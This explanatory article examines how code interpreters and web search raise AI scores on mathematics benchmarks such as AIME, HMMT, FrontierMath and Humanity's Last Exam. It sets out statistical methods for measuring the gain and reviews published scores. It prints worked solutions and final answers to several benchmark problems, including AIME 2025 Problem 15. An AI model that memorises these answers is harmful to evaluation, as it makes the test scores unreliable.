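# How much code interpreters and web search raise AI scores on frontier mathematics benchmarks

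## What the benchmarks ask and what the tools do

AI developers measure the mathematical ability of language models with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions whose answers the graders already know. For many models, the developer publishes two scores on the same benchmark. One is from a no-tools run, in which the model can only generate text before it answers. The other, with a label such as "with tools" or "with Python", is from a run in which the model can also use a code interpreter, a web search tool, or both. A code interpreter runs code the model writes, usually in Python, and returns the output. A web search tool returns search results and, in most set-ups, the text of pages the model opens. The tool gap is a model's score with a stated set of tools minus its score on the same questions without them.

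The scores with and without tools are not enough to tell a reader why they differ. A program may have checked thousands of cases that the model would otherwise have had to reason about, or a search may have found a theorem or a page with the answer on it. The run with tools may also have had a different prompt or a higher limit on text, in which case part of the gap has little to do with tools. The plausibility of each explanation depends a good deal on what the questions require.

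### The benchmarks

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a three-hour, 15-question contest for strong high-school students. Every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, and every question can be solved with pre-calculus methods. Contestants may not use calculators. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA), which organises the contest, gives these rules in *AIME (American Invitational Mathematics Competitions)*, a page last updated in 2002, and they still held in 2026. AI benchmarks usually combine the year's two exams, AIME I and AIME II, into one 30-question set. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, does this with the exams of February 6 and 12, 2025. The questions are public. UK Government BEIS's *AIME 2025*, an open implementation of the test, loads them and their answers from a dataset on the sharing site Hugging Face and accepts only exact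 matches. The MAA announced in August 2026 that the 2027 contest will have no second exam, so an "AIME 2027" benchmark would have only 15 questions.

HMMT is a harder high-school tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT. Its February edition has three individual tests of ten short-answer problems each, a 36-question team event and a team round that requires proofs. According to HMMT's *Testing Information*, the individual problems range from the middle of the AIME to the level of national olympiads, and contestants may not bring calculators, notes or laptops. HMMT posts its problems in a public archive. The answers are often fractions, radicals or symbolic constants, so a grader has to check for mathematical equivalence rather than compare strings.

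The size of the HMMT set depends on the year. MathArena, a project of ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, runs models on competitions soon after they take place. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) used 30 problems from February 2025, and a later paper from the project, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), used 33 from February 2026. The three individual tests contain fewer than 33 problems in total, so the newer set apparently includes problems from other rounds.

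Unlike AIME and HMMT, FrontierMath is not a test for work by hand. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had mathematicians write original problems for it. A typical problem would take a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest would take days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* puts the benchmark at 338 problems as of June 12, 2026, with 295 in Tiers 1-3 and 43 in the more difficult Tier 4. Ten problems from Tiers 1-3 and two from Tier 4 are public. Epoch AI keeps the other 285 and 41 private and by default reports scores on those. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to a subset. The version matters because v2 corrected 135 problems and dropped 12. A model submits its answer as a short Python function that returns an integer, a symbolic expression or some other object, and Epoch AI's standard evaluation already includes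 Python.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 public questions across more than a hundred subjects, plus a private set held back to detect models that have overfitted to the public ones (Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, 2026, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*). Mathematics is the largest subject at 41%, or about 1,025 questions, so most of a score on the full exam comes from other subjects. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice with five or more options, and the rest require a short exact answer. Around 14% require an image. The organisers tested every question on several frontier models before human review and kept only those the models failed.

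HLE had a rule about web search but no equivalent of the calculator ban. Contributors had to write "non-searchable" questions, meaning that neither memory nor simple retrieval should be enough to answer them. This protects less than it seems to, because a question may resist a quick lookup and still become much easier for a solver who finds the right definition and the right theorem on two different pages. Also, once the questions were public, other people could write about them.

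*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) tests proof writing with a private, growing collection of problems commissioned from research mathematicians. The edition with results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 has 77 problems, 23 of which their authors describe as open research questions, and 129 follow-up subquestions with final answers. Each problem's author grades the proof from 0 to 3, while a program grades the subquestions. The instructions steer authors away from computational problems, but the test environment is modelled on a mathematician's working environment and includes Python, a Linux command line, the mathematics system SageMath and web search.

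### What happens in a tool call

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and cannot run anything itself. The harness, the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory management and limits during a test, runs code for it. The prompt lists the tools and the format for calling them. When the model writes a block of code in that format, the harness pauses generation and runs the code, normally in a sandbox that isolates it from other machines. The harness then adds the output to the context, which is the text the model takes as input for its next token. The model may then correct a bug or try another approach, and the cycle repeats until it submits an answer or reaches a limit.

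Search works the same way, except that the model writes a query. The harness sends the query to a search engine and appends a list of results. In most set-ups, the model can then retrieve the text of a page.

How much a model can do with a tool depends on the tool's limits. According to Epoch AI's prompt, which is identical in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the Python tool returns only what a program prints. It keeps nothing between calls, so each program has to import its libraries and define its variables again. Each program also stops after 30 seconds, so a model can't complete a search through cases that would take an hour unless it first finds a way to shrink the search. The command line in IMProofBench has a persistent file system, where a model can save intermediate results. For Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems meant to be solved by programming,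 Balunovic and colleagues allowed Python and C++ but no more than 20 executions per problem.

### What code can supply

The most obvious benefit of a code interpreter is exact arithmetic. A model that multiplies two long numbers in text can get a digit wrong and use the wrong result in later steps, whereas Python's integers are exact at any size that fits in memory.

Code helps more on problems that can be solved by exhaustive enumeration. Question 6 of the first AIME paper of 2022 asks for the number of integer pairs (a, b) such that the sequence 3, 4, 5, a, b, 30, 40, 50 is strictly increasing and no four of its terms form an arithmetic progression. Contestants, who have only pencil and paper, can note that a and b must lie between 6 and 29, which allows 276 pairs. They then have to find every pair that completes a progression, without counting any pair twice. There are 48 such pairs, so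 the answer is 228. A program can skip that casework and test every pair with two nested loops. Each pair gives an eight-term sequence with 70 sets of four terms, so the full search takes about 19,000 checks and finishes in a moment.

Models can also use code for symbolic algebra. Libraries such as SymPy factor polynomials, solve systems of equations and simplify expressions without rounding, and SageMath and the group-theory program GAP do similar work with more advanced objects. Code can check guesses numerically too. A model that suspects a closed form for an integral can evaluate both to fifty digits and compare them. A match is not a proof, but a benchmark that grades only final answers does not require one. Balunovic and colleagues call this a general weakness of such benchmarks, since a model can reach the right answer by pattern recognition or brute force.

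Code cannot translate the problem into something computable. One sample question from HLE defines "natural cotransformations" between two functors (structure-preserving maps between categories) and asks how many there are in a case built from the symmetric groups on 4 and 7 letters. The answer is a single number, but a program has nothing to count until the model has worked out from the definition what the objects are.

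One published IMProofBench problem falls somewhere between these cases. The main question is to find a closed formula for N_g, the number of stable graphs of genus g with exactly three edges, up to isomorphism. The subquestions are to compute N_3, N_8 and N_10000. Direct enumeration could plausibly give N_3 and perhaps N_8, but not N_10000. However, one of the two solutions that Schmitt and colleagues summarise ended with an unsimplified sum from 1 to g, which a program can evaluate almost instantly for g = 10000. A model that can run code could therefore get N_10000 right after doing only part of the mathematics, although the grader gave that solution two points out of three because the main question required a closed formula.

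### What search can supply

The summaries of the same two solutions also record an attempt to look up the sequence in the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. Mathematicians commonly compute some values and then check whether the sequence is already known. Search can also supply the definition of an unfamiliar term, the exact hypotheses of a theorem, or a known special case that the model can use to test its own formula. This helps most when a problem is hard because it requires specialised knowledge, as is often true in HLE and IMProofBench. AIME questions don't require knowledge of the literature, so search has little legitimate use there, and full solutions are easy to find online.

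At worst, search supplies the answer itself. Search-time contamination occurs when a model retrieves material derived from the test, such as a copy of the question with its answer. The risk is greatest for questions taken from published papers. MathArena builds its research-level sets from recent papers on the preprint server arXiv, and the source of a question may contain the result. *Beyond Benchmarks* gives this as the reason for running these sets without any tool calls, which also rules out the code interpreter.

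### What the label and the score leave open

"With tools" has no fixed meaning. It can mean Python alone, as in FrontierMath's standard set-up, or search alone. In IMProofBench it means Python, a command line, SageMath and search, plus a dedicated tool for submitting the answer. Other harnesses add memory management, which lets a model drop or condense earlier text and keep working for longer. The gap between scores with and without one of these packages cannot be attributed to Python alone. *Beyond Benchmarks* warns that tool configuration and other implementation details can make a model look weaker than it is, and its team tries to reproduce a developer's own figures before publishing different ones.

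The token budget is the most text, counted in tokens, that a model may read and write on one question. FrontierMath allows 1,000,000 tokens. IMProofBench allows 300,000 for a main problem and 100,000 for each follow-up. Where input counts toward the budget, as in FrontierMath, long printouts use it up. In the HLE paper's analysis of several reasoning models, accuracy rose with output length up to about 16,000 tokens and fell beyond that. But the analysis sorted answers by length, and harder questions may draw longer answers, so it does not show how a larger budget would have affected accuracy on a given question.

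Most published scores are pass@1, the share of questions answered correctly on a single attempt, often averaged over several runs. MathArena, for instance, averages the scores of four responses to each question. For a consensus score, the model answers the same question many times, and only its most frequent answer counts. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a question, gets it right four times and gives six different wrong answers. Its pass@1 on that question is 0.4, but its consensus score is 1. If the six wrong answers had been the same, its consensus score would have been 0. Subtracting a pass@1 score without tools from a consensus score with tools therefore does not measure the gain from tools alone, because the scoring method also changed.

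A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Epoch AI describes HLE as a response to this problem in older tests, and *Beyond Benchmarks* reported in May 2026 that frontier models had saturated the easier final-answer competitions on MathArena. Saturation also limits what a tool gap can measure, because a model that already answers 29 of 30 AIME questions without tools can gain at most one more question with them.

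## Calculating the tool gap and its uncertainty

Comparing how well two models use tools requires a measure that accounts for their starting scores and an estimate of how far each score could have moved by chance. A model that can gain only one more AIME question with tools may still use them better than a model that gains hundreds of questions on a longer exam.

### Three measures of the gap

Let p0 be the score without tools and p1 the score with them, both as proportions between 0 and 1. The simplest measure is the tool gap in percentage points:

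100 × (p1 − p0)

A gap of 8 points means eight more correct answers per hundred questions. Error reduction is the share of the no-tools errors that disappears when the model has tools:

(p1 − p0) / (1 − p0)

A rise from 90% to 95% and a rise from 40% to 70% both halve the errors, although the gaps are 5 and 30 points. The reduction is net of any new errors the tools cause, so fixing seven errors and making a new one counts the same as fixing six.

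The difference in log-odds starts from the odds of a correct answer, p / (1 − p), which are 4 to 1 for a score of 80%:

ln(p1 / (1 − p1)) − ln(p0 / (1 − p0))

A log odds ratio of 0 means that tools made no difference, and 0.69 means that they doubled the odds of a correct answer. This measure treats the two ends of the scale alike. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 95% to 99% both come to 1.65, even though the first cuts errors by 4% and the second by 80%.

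OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 94.6% on AIME 2025 without tools, at high reasoning effort. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) repeats the figure and adds in a footnote that readers should not directly compare AIME results with tools to those of models without them. GPT-5's score of 99.6% with Python has a weaker source, Wizwand's *Mathematics on AIME Art of Problem Solving 2025 2026 (Score)*, a third-party leaderboard with entries from April 2026. The leaderboard's no-tools figure for GPT-5 matches OpenAI's, which suggests that both scores are for the 2025 exam.

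Anthropic reports HLE scores of 56.8% and 64.7% for Claude Mythos Preview in its 2026 system card. The scores for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, released in August 2026, also come from its developer, DeepSeek, and appear in the copy of the model card on Unsloth's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*.

| Model and benchmark | Without tools | With tools | Percentage points | Error reduction | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
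| GPT-5, AIME 2025 | 94.6% | 99.6% | 5.0 | 92.6% | 2.65 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, HLE | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18.3% | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, HLE | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 | 30.2% | 0.70 |

DeepSeek's model gains the most points and GPT-5 the fewest. On the other two measures, GPT-5 ranks first by a wide margin and Mythos Preview ranks last. GPT-5's 5-point gain eliminates about 93% of its errors.

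Percentage points show how many more questions a model solves with tools, but they are a poor guide to whether tools matter more to one model than to another when the two start from different scores. No formula can make these three rows fairly comparable, because the exams and the tools differ. GPT-5 had Python, Mythos Preview had web search and code execution, and DeepSeek's model card does not name the tools for HLE.

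### Ceilings and floors

GPT-5 scored 94.6% on AIME 2025 without tools, so tools could add at most 5.4 points. As models improve without tools, the point gap on an old benchmark therefore has to shrink, even if the tools are as useful as before.

A model that scores 2% has 98 points to gain, but the difficulty of the questions limits how much tools can help. Such a model is probably several steps away from most of the answers, and a code interpreter that takes care of one step will not change the result. If tools doubled the odds of success whatever the starting score, a model at 50% would rise to 66.7%, a gap of 16.7 points. A model at 2% would gain only 1.9 points, and one at 98% would gain 1.0. Real tools help a great deal on some questions and not at all on others, but the gap is still likely to be small wherever most questions are far too hard or far too easy for the model.

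Error reduction and log-odds correct for the ceiling, but close to it a single answer can change both substantially. A score of 99.6% on 30 questions is 29.88 correct answers, so it has to be an average over several runs. Eight runs would fit, though this is a guess. In 240 attempts, 13 wrong answers give 94.6% and one gives 99.6%. With one more wrong answer in the Python runs, the error reduction would fall from 92% to 85% and the difference in log-odds from 2.62 to 1.92, while the gap in percentage points would shrink by only 0.4. With no wrong answers in the Python runs, the difference in log-odds would be infinite.

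### The standard error of one score

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives it by treating a benchmark's questions as a random draw from such a supply. If the model answers each question once, each answer scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which has a variance of p(1 − p). The variances of independent answers add up, so the total over n questions has a variance of n × p(1 − p). Dividing the total by n to get the score divides the variance by n², and the square root of the result is the standard error:

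SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model that scores 50%, the standard error is 9.1 points on the 30 questions of AIME 2025 and 1.0 point on the 2,500 questions of HLE. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so it is about ±18 points on AIME 2025 and ±2 points on HLE.

Such intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Thirty results can be too few for this approximation. For a score of 94.6% on 30 questions, the formula gives an interval that runs up to 102.7%, and for a perfect score it gives no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found in simulations that nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older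 method that stays between 0% and 100%. For 30 correct answers out of 30, the Wilson interval runs from 88.6% to 100%.

### What more runs can and cannot fix

A model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from having one particular set of questions rather than another. Let S be the average variance between attempts at the same question, D the variance between questions in the model's chance of success, and K the number of runs. The variance of the average score is then

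(D + S / K) / n

Running each question more times shrinks only the S term. In an example from Miller, the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes D equal to 1/12 and S equal to 1/6. On 30 questions, the standard error is then 9.1 points after one run and 6.5 after four, and it stays above 5.3 however many runs are added. On 2,500 questions, a single run gives a standard error of 1.0 point.

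A common shortcut is to pool the runs, so that eight runs on 30 questions count as 240 questions. For a score of 94.6%, this lowers the standard error from 4.1 points to 1.5, but the lower figure would be right only if the model had the same chance of success on every question. The spread of scores from run to run has a similar defect, because it reflects only prediction noise. This spread is enough to judge whether Python raised a model's expected score on the 30 questions of AIME 2025, but not to support a claim about competition mathematics in general.

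Lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, is not a substitute for more runs. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test where setting the temperature to zero removes the prediction noise but triples the variance between questions.

### Pairing the two runs

Both runs use the same questions, so an easy set raises both scores, and much of that effect cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. The gap is still uncertain because of randomness in the model's answers in each run and because tools help more on some questions than on others. A paired comparison takes advantage of the shared questions by comparing the two runs on each one.

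With one run in each condition, it needs only two counts. Let b be the number of questions the model solves only with tools, and c the number it solves only without them. Questions that it gets right both times or wrong both times do not affect the gap, which is (b − c) / n. To find the standard error, score each question +1, −1 or 0 for the change in its result. The average of the squared changes is (b + c) / n, and subtracting the square of the average change gives their variance. Dividing by n and taking the square root gives

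SE of the gap = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

The following example is invented. A model answers 30 questions once without tools and once with Python.

| | Right without tools | Wrong without tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with Python | 20 | 7 | 27 |
| Wrong with Python | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 21 | 9 | 30 |

The score rises from 70% to 90%, a gap of (7 − 1) / 30, or 20 points. The error reduction is 6/9, or 67%, and the difference in log-odds is 1.35. The standard error of the gap is √(8 − 36/30) / 30, or 8.7 points, so the 95% interval runs from 3 to 37 points. An analyst who had only the two totals would have to combine the standard errors of the scores without tools (SE0) and with tools (SE1) as √(SE0² + SE1²), which gives 10.0 points and an interval from 0.4 to 39.6 points.

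Both intervals exclude zero, but with so few questions an exact check is useful. Eight questions changed their result, seven in one direction and one in the other. If Python made no difference, each would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least this uneven would happen in 18 cases out of 256, or 7% of the time. By this calculation, called the sign test, the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. The sign test does not depend on the bell curve, so it is more reliable here than the intervals.

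The same totals of 21 correct answers without Python and 27 with it could also come from different results on individual questions. If Python had corrected six wrong answers and introduced no new errors, the standard error would be 7.3 points and the sign test would give a p-value of 3%. If it had corrected nine and introduced three new errors, the standard error would be 11.0 points and the p-value 15%.

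When each condition has several runs, the analyst averages the results for each question within each condition, takes the difference between the two averages, and divides the standard deviation of those differences by √n to get the standard error. Wang shows that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, an unpaired comparison of single runs can detect a difference of about 11 points between typical pairs of models that score around 50%. Pairing alone or averaging alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. One model with and without tools may behave differently from a pair of different models, especially if code solves a whole class of problems that the model otherwise fails.

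### Working from published totals

Developers seldom publish the per-question results that a paired comparison needs, and many do not publish error bars either. For HLE, Anthropic gives two averages with no interval, and DeepSeek's model card also gives only two numbers. *evalci* (2026), a paper about a software library for analysing evaluations, describes the usual practice as reporting a score as if it were exact. Published error bars may also be too narrow. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

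A reader can still use the unpaired formula. It usually overstates the uncertainty, because the same questions tend to be hard for a model with and without tools, and because averaging over runs removes some of the noise. For GPT-5 on AIME 2025, the formula gives a standard error of 4.3 points for a gap of 5.0 points. That gap is one and a half questions out of 30, so the 93% error reduction is weak evidence about mathematics problems in general.

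The HLE gaps are much more certain, with standard errors of about 1.4 points for gaps of 7.9 and 17.3. DeepSeek's standard error assumes that the model was tested on all 2,500 questions. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* lists the model as accepting only text, and if DeepSeek left out the roughly 14% of questions that need an image, the standard error would be 1.5 points. Either way, the gaps are very unlikely to be due to chance. A difference in set-up is still a possible explanation, because the Mythos Preview run with tools also used context compaction to manage memory, up to a total of 3 million tokens.

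Wang offers a rule of thumb that gives a less cautious estimate. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, the paired standard error of a difference was usually close to the standard error of a single score. By this rule, the uncertainty is about 4 points for GPT-5 and 1 point for each HLE gap, although the rule also comes from comparisons between different models.

Miller recommends that developers report the correlation r between the two sets of per-question scores, from which anyone can calculate the paired standard error as √(SE0² + SE1² − 2r × SE0 × SE1). For single runs, the counts b and c would be enough. Developers could publish either without revealing the content of a private benchmark such as FrontierMath.

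## Judging code-interpreter scores on AIME and HMMT

Five OpenAI models released between April and August 2025 scored 5.0 to 9.5 percentage points higher on AIME 2025 with tools than without. On a 30-question exam, that is about 1.5 to 3 more correct answers.

All the no-tools scores below are OpenAI's own, at high reasoning effort. Those for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 come from OpenAI's GPT-5 developer announcement of August 7, 2025. OpenAI (2025) published the Python scores for o3 and o4-mini when it released the models on April 16. The scores for the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), dated August 5.

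| Model, AIME 2025 | Without tools | With tools | Tool gap (points) | Extra questions out of 30 | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 88.9% | 98.4% | 9.5 | 2.9 | 86% |
| o4-mini | 92.7% | 99.5% | 6.8 | 2.0 | 93% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.5% | 97.9% | 5.4 | 1.6 | 72% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 91.7% | 98.7% | 7.0 | 2.1 | 84% |
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 99.6% | 5.0 | 1.5 | 93% |

OpenAI also reports that o3 and o4-mini each reached 100% with Python by consensus over eight attempts. Subtracting o3's no-tools score from that figure would give a gap of 11.1 points instead of 9.5.

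The tools may not be the same in every row. OpenAI states that o3 and o4-mini had a Python interpreter. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI labels the scores only "with tools", and it trained these models to use both a web browser and a Python notebook that keeps its variables between calls. They probably had only Python for a mathematics contest, but a browser could have raised their scores because solutions to AIME 2025 are easy to find online.

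### Pairs with a missing half

The evidence for GPT-5's 99.6% still comes from third-party sites. AI Stats' *GPT 5* lists a self-reported score of 1.00 on AIME 2025 "With Python", which matches 99.6% after rounding. *GPT-5 Benchmarks*, a blog post by the software company Vellum, attributes the 99.6% to GPT-5 without Python. That contradicts OpenAI's 94.6% and would mean Python could add at most 0.4 points.

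*AgentMath* (2025), a paper on training models to reason with code, lists xAI's Grok 4 model at 98.8% on AIME 2025 with tools but gives no score without them. According to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, xAI also reported higher scores with Python than without on both AIME and HMMT. Neither source gives the size of the difference.

The leaderboard site Wizwand has entries from early 2026 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro (95%) and for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (92.8%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (87%), but it does not show whether the models used tools. They probably did not, since the same list has GPT-5 at 94.6%, its no-tools score, but this is too uncertain to calculate the gap between scores with and without tools.

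Leaderboards can also disagree about a single model. Wizwand lists Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking at 94.5%, while LLM Stats lists it at 100%. Different tool settings could explain the discrepancy. A copy of Moonshot's model card on Hugging Face describes separate AIME and HMMT runs with and without Python. The scores are averages of 32 runs without tools and 16 runs with Python. Having fewer runs makes the Python scores somewhat noisier but doesn't favour either setting. LLM Stats marks all 113 of its AIME 2025 scores as self-reported and none as verified.

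HMMT left these models more room to improve than AIME did. Without tools on HMMT 2025, OpenAI reports 81.7% for o3, 85.0% for o4-mini and 93.3% for GPT-5, so Python could have added up to 18.3 points for o3, compared with 11.1 on AIME. *AgentMath* reports 83.0% for o4-mini, two points below OpenAI's figure, which is one reason to take no-tools scores from the developer. AI Stats lists a score of 0.97 for GPT-5 without specifying whether it used tools. That score must come from a different run than OpenAI's 93.3%. If the run used Python, the gap is about four points, or one question out of 30.

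### Why the smaller gpt-oss model's lead means little

With tools, gpt-oss-20b scored 98.7% on AIME 2025 and gpt-oss-120b scored 97.9%, although the larger model has more than five times as many parameters. The 0.8-point difference is a quarter of one question. The standard error of the difference, using the unpaired formula for a single run, is 3.3 points, four times the difference. Extra runs would remove only part of that error.

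The model card also has results for AIME 2024 and for lower reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the models reason before they answer. Each cell gives the score without tools, the score with tools and the difference.

| Model and exam | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME 2024 | 56.3 → 75.4 (19.1) | 80.4 → 87.9 (7.5) | 95.8 → 96.6 (0.8) |
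| gpt-oss-20b, AIME 2024 | 42.1 → 61.2 (19.1) | 80.0 → 86.0 (6.0) | 92.1 → 96.0 (3.9) |
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME 2025 | 50.4 → 72.9 (22.5) | 80.0 → 91.6 (11.6) | 92.5 → 97.9 (5.4) |
| gpt-oss-20b, AIME 2025 | 37.1 → 57.5 (20.4) | 72.1 → 90.4 (18.3) | 91.7 → 98.7 (7.0) |

The larger model leads in 11 of the 12 possible comparisons, including by 15.4 points on AIME 2025 at low effort with tools. In the other comparison, the smaller model scores 98.7% and the larger model 97.9%. These results give no reason to think that the smaller model is better at mathematics or at using Python.

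OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* claims that gpt-oss-120b does better than o4-mini on AIME 2024 and 2025, but this holds only on AIME 2024 without tools. With tools, OpenAI's chart shows o4-mini ahead by 98.7% to 96.6% on AIME 2024 and by 99.5% to 97.9% on AIME 2025. Without tools, gpt-oss-120b leads on AIME 2024, where *AgentMath* gives o4-mini 93.4%, and trails by 0.2 points on AIME 2025. Most of these differences are too small to support a ranking.

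The gain from tools also depends on the exam. At medium effort without tools, gpt-oss-120b scores 80.4% on AIME 2024 and 80.0% on AIME 2025. Tools add 7.5 points to the first score and 11.6 to the second. The 4.1-point difference between these gains is little more than one question. The published totals don't show which questions account for it, though AIME 2025 included one that is far easier with a computer.

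### Problem 15 with code and by hand

In Problem 15 of AIME 2025, contestants must count the ordered triples of positive integers (a, b, c), each at most 3⁶, for which a³ + b³ + c³ is a multiple of 3⁷. They answer with the remainder when this count is divided by 1,000, because AIME answers can't exceed 999.

The most direct program tries every triple. With 729 choices for each number, that is about 387 million triples, which could take a minute or more in plain Python. A faster program first computes the remainder of each of the 729 cubes on division by 3⁷, or 2,187, and counts how often each remainder occurs. Then, for each pair (a, b), it looks up how many values of c make a³ + b³ + c³ a multiple of 2,187. There are 729², or 531,441, pairs, so this version should finish in about a second. The count is 885,735 and the answer is 735.

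Solving the problem by hand requires a case analysis on divisibility by 3. The cube of a multiple of 3 leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 9, and any other cube leaves 1 or 8. Any multiple of 2,187 is also a multiple of 9, so three cubes can add up to a multiple of 2,187 only if all three numbers are multiples of 3, or if exactly one is and the other two cubes leave remainders of 1 and 8.

The solver then has to know how many values of the third number work once the first two are chosen. Of the numbers up to 729, 486 are not multiples of 3. If two of these, x and y, had cubes with the same remainder on division by 2,187, then x³ − y³ would be a multiple of 3⁷. It factors as (x − y)(x² + xy + y²), and the second factor here is divisible by 3 but not by 9, so x − y would have to be a multiple of 3⁶, which is impossible for two different numbers between 1 and 729. The 486 cubes therefore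 leave 486 different remainders. Each is 1 or 8 more than a multiple of 9, and only 486 remainders below 2,187 have that form, so every one of them occurs exactly once.

This leaves three cases to count:

1. Exactly one number is a multiple of 3. It can be in any of three positions and has 243 possible values. One of the other two numbers has 486, and the last number then has only one. The total is 3 × 243 × 486 = 354,294.
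2. All three are multiples of 3, but only one is a multiple of 9. Dividing each number by 3 gives three numbers up to 243 whose cubes must add up to a multiple of 81. The same argument applies, except that the last number now has nine possible values. The total is 3 × 81 × 162 × 9 = 354,294.
3. All three are multiples of 9. Write them as 9u, 9v and 9w, with u, v and w no greater than 81. The condition becomes that u + v + w is a multiple of 3. Any u and v will do, and each pair leaves 27 choices for w, so the total is 81 × 81 × 27 = 177,147.

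The three totals add up to 885,735, which agrees with the program. A model with Python can skip these steps. None of them is very advanced, but a solver without Python has to find the right cases and avoid a mistake in any of them.

Epoch AI ran Grok 4 on this problem 100 times through xAI's API, and the model got it right twice. At that rate, the problem adds almost nothing to a no-tools score. If code raised the success rate from 2% to 100%, this problem alone would add 3.3 points to the gap between scores with and without tools on a 30-question exam. GPT-5's entire gap on AIME 2025 is 5.0 points.

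### Problems where code saves less

Epoch AI's 2025 review of Grok 4 combined AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and two years of the OTIS Mock AIME, a practice exam in the AIME format. The combined set had 105 problems, including four that no model in the independent test data had solved. Problem 15 was one of the four, and Problem 14 of the 2024 OTIS exam was another. In the OTIS problem, someone cuts an equilateral triangle into six pieces with three equal cuts, flips three of the pieces over and rearranges all six into a larger equilateral triangle with a hexagonal hole. The sides of the hole alternate between 3 and 2, and the task is to find the length of the cuts.

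The reference solution labels the lengths in the diagram, finds five relationships between them and solves the resulting equations. A Python interpreter can do the last step, but it helps little until the model has worked out where every piece goes after the flips and written the equations. Epoch AI considers working out the positions the likely source of the difficulty.

Code also adds little when a model already succeeds without it. Solving Problem 9 of AIME 2025 means finding the point in the fourth quadrant where the parabola y = x² − 4 crosses a copy of itself rotated 60 degrees about the origin. Models usually substitute one curve's equation into the other and solve the resulting fourth-degree equation. Python could solve that equation at once, but every frontier model Epoch AI looked at already solved the problem reliably.

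One HMMT problem from February 2025 is harder to classify. It asks for the probability that a line through two random points in a regular hexagon crosses a pair of opposite sides. Grok 4 was the first model on MathArena to solve it, by setting up an integral over four variables. With Python, a model could simulate a million pairs of points and estimate the probability to within about 0.001. HMMT requires an exact answer, so the estimate would be enough only if the model could recognise the exact value from it. The estimate would still be a good check for mistakes in the integral.

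### Whether Python belongs in these contests

Epoch AI argues that readers should disregard the Python scores on AIME and HMMT. The contest writers designed the problems to be solved by hand and did not intend them to remain hard for someone who can write code. Epoch AI cites Problem 15 as an example and calls some of xAI's charts misleading. xAI paid for the review, but Epoch AI kept editorial control.

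When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it acknowledged that access to a computer makes AIME meaningfully easier. It warned against comparing the models' Python scores with those of models that had no tools, and later gave the same warning for GPT-5. OpenAI presents the scores as an example of how effectively the models use available tools.

It is reasonable to report AIME and HMMT scores with a code interpreter. OpenAI and xAI both trained their models to use tools through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to success on practice tasks, and they need some way to check that the training worked. Access to Python also doesn't guarantee correct answers, since gpt-oss-20b at low effort still got 42.5% of AIME 2025 wrong with tools. A model has to identify a problem as suitable for enumeration, translate it correctly and write a program that finishes in time. Tools can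 even lower performance. On Codeforces, a programming contest site, gpt-oss-20b at low effort had a rating of 1,366 without a command line and 1,251 with one. Finally, someone who wants correct answers would normally let the model run code.

AIME is nonetheless a poor test of skill with tools. The with-tools scores in the first table run from 97.9% to 99.6%, a range of half a question. Models that use Python well and models that use it badly could both score in that range, because many of the problems need no code and the rest may need only a few lines. The gap between scores with and without tools doesn't isolate the skill either, because it depends on how many of that year's problems can be solved by enumerating cases and how many of those the model could already solve without tools.

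OpenAI's warning applies most clearly to comparisons between different models, and the company's own with-tools chart includes one. The chart shows gpt-oss-20b at 98.7% on AIME 2025 and o3-mini, an older model, at 86.5%. An asterisk marks o3-mini because, according to the model card, it had no tools. Without that note, gpt-oss-20b appears to lead by 12.2 points, but its lead is 5.2 points when neither model uses tools. Subtracting a model's score without tools from its score with tools avoids this error, but the result shows only how much tools helped that model on that exam.

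### When models no longer need Python

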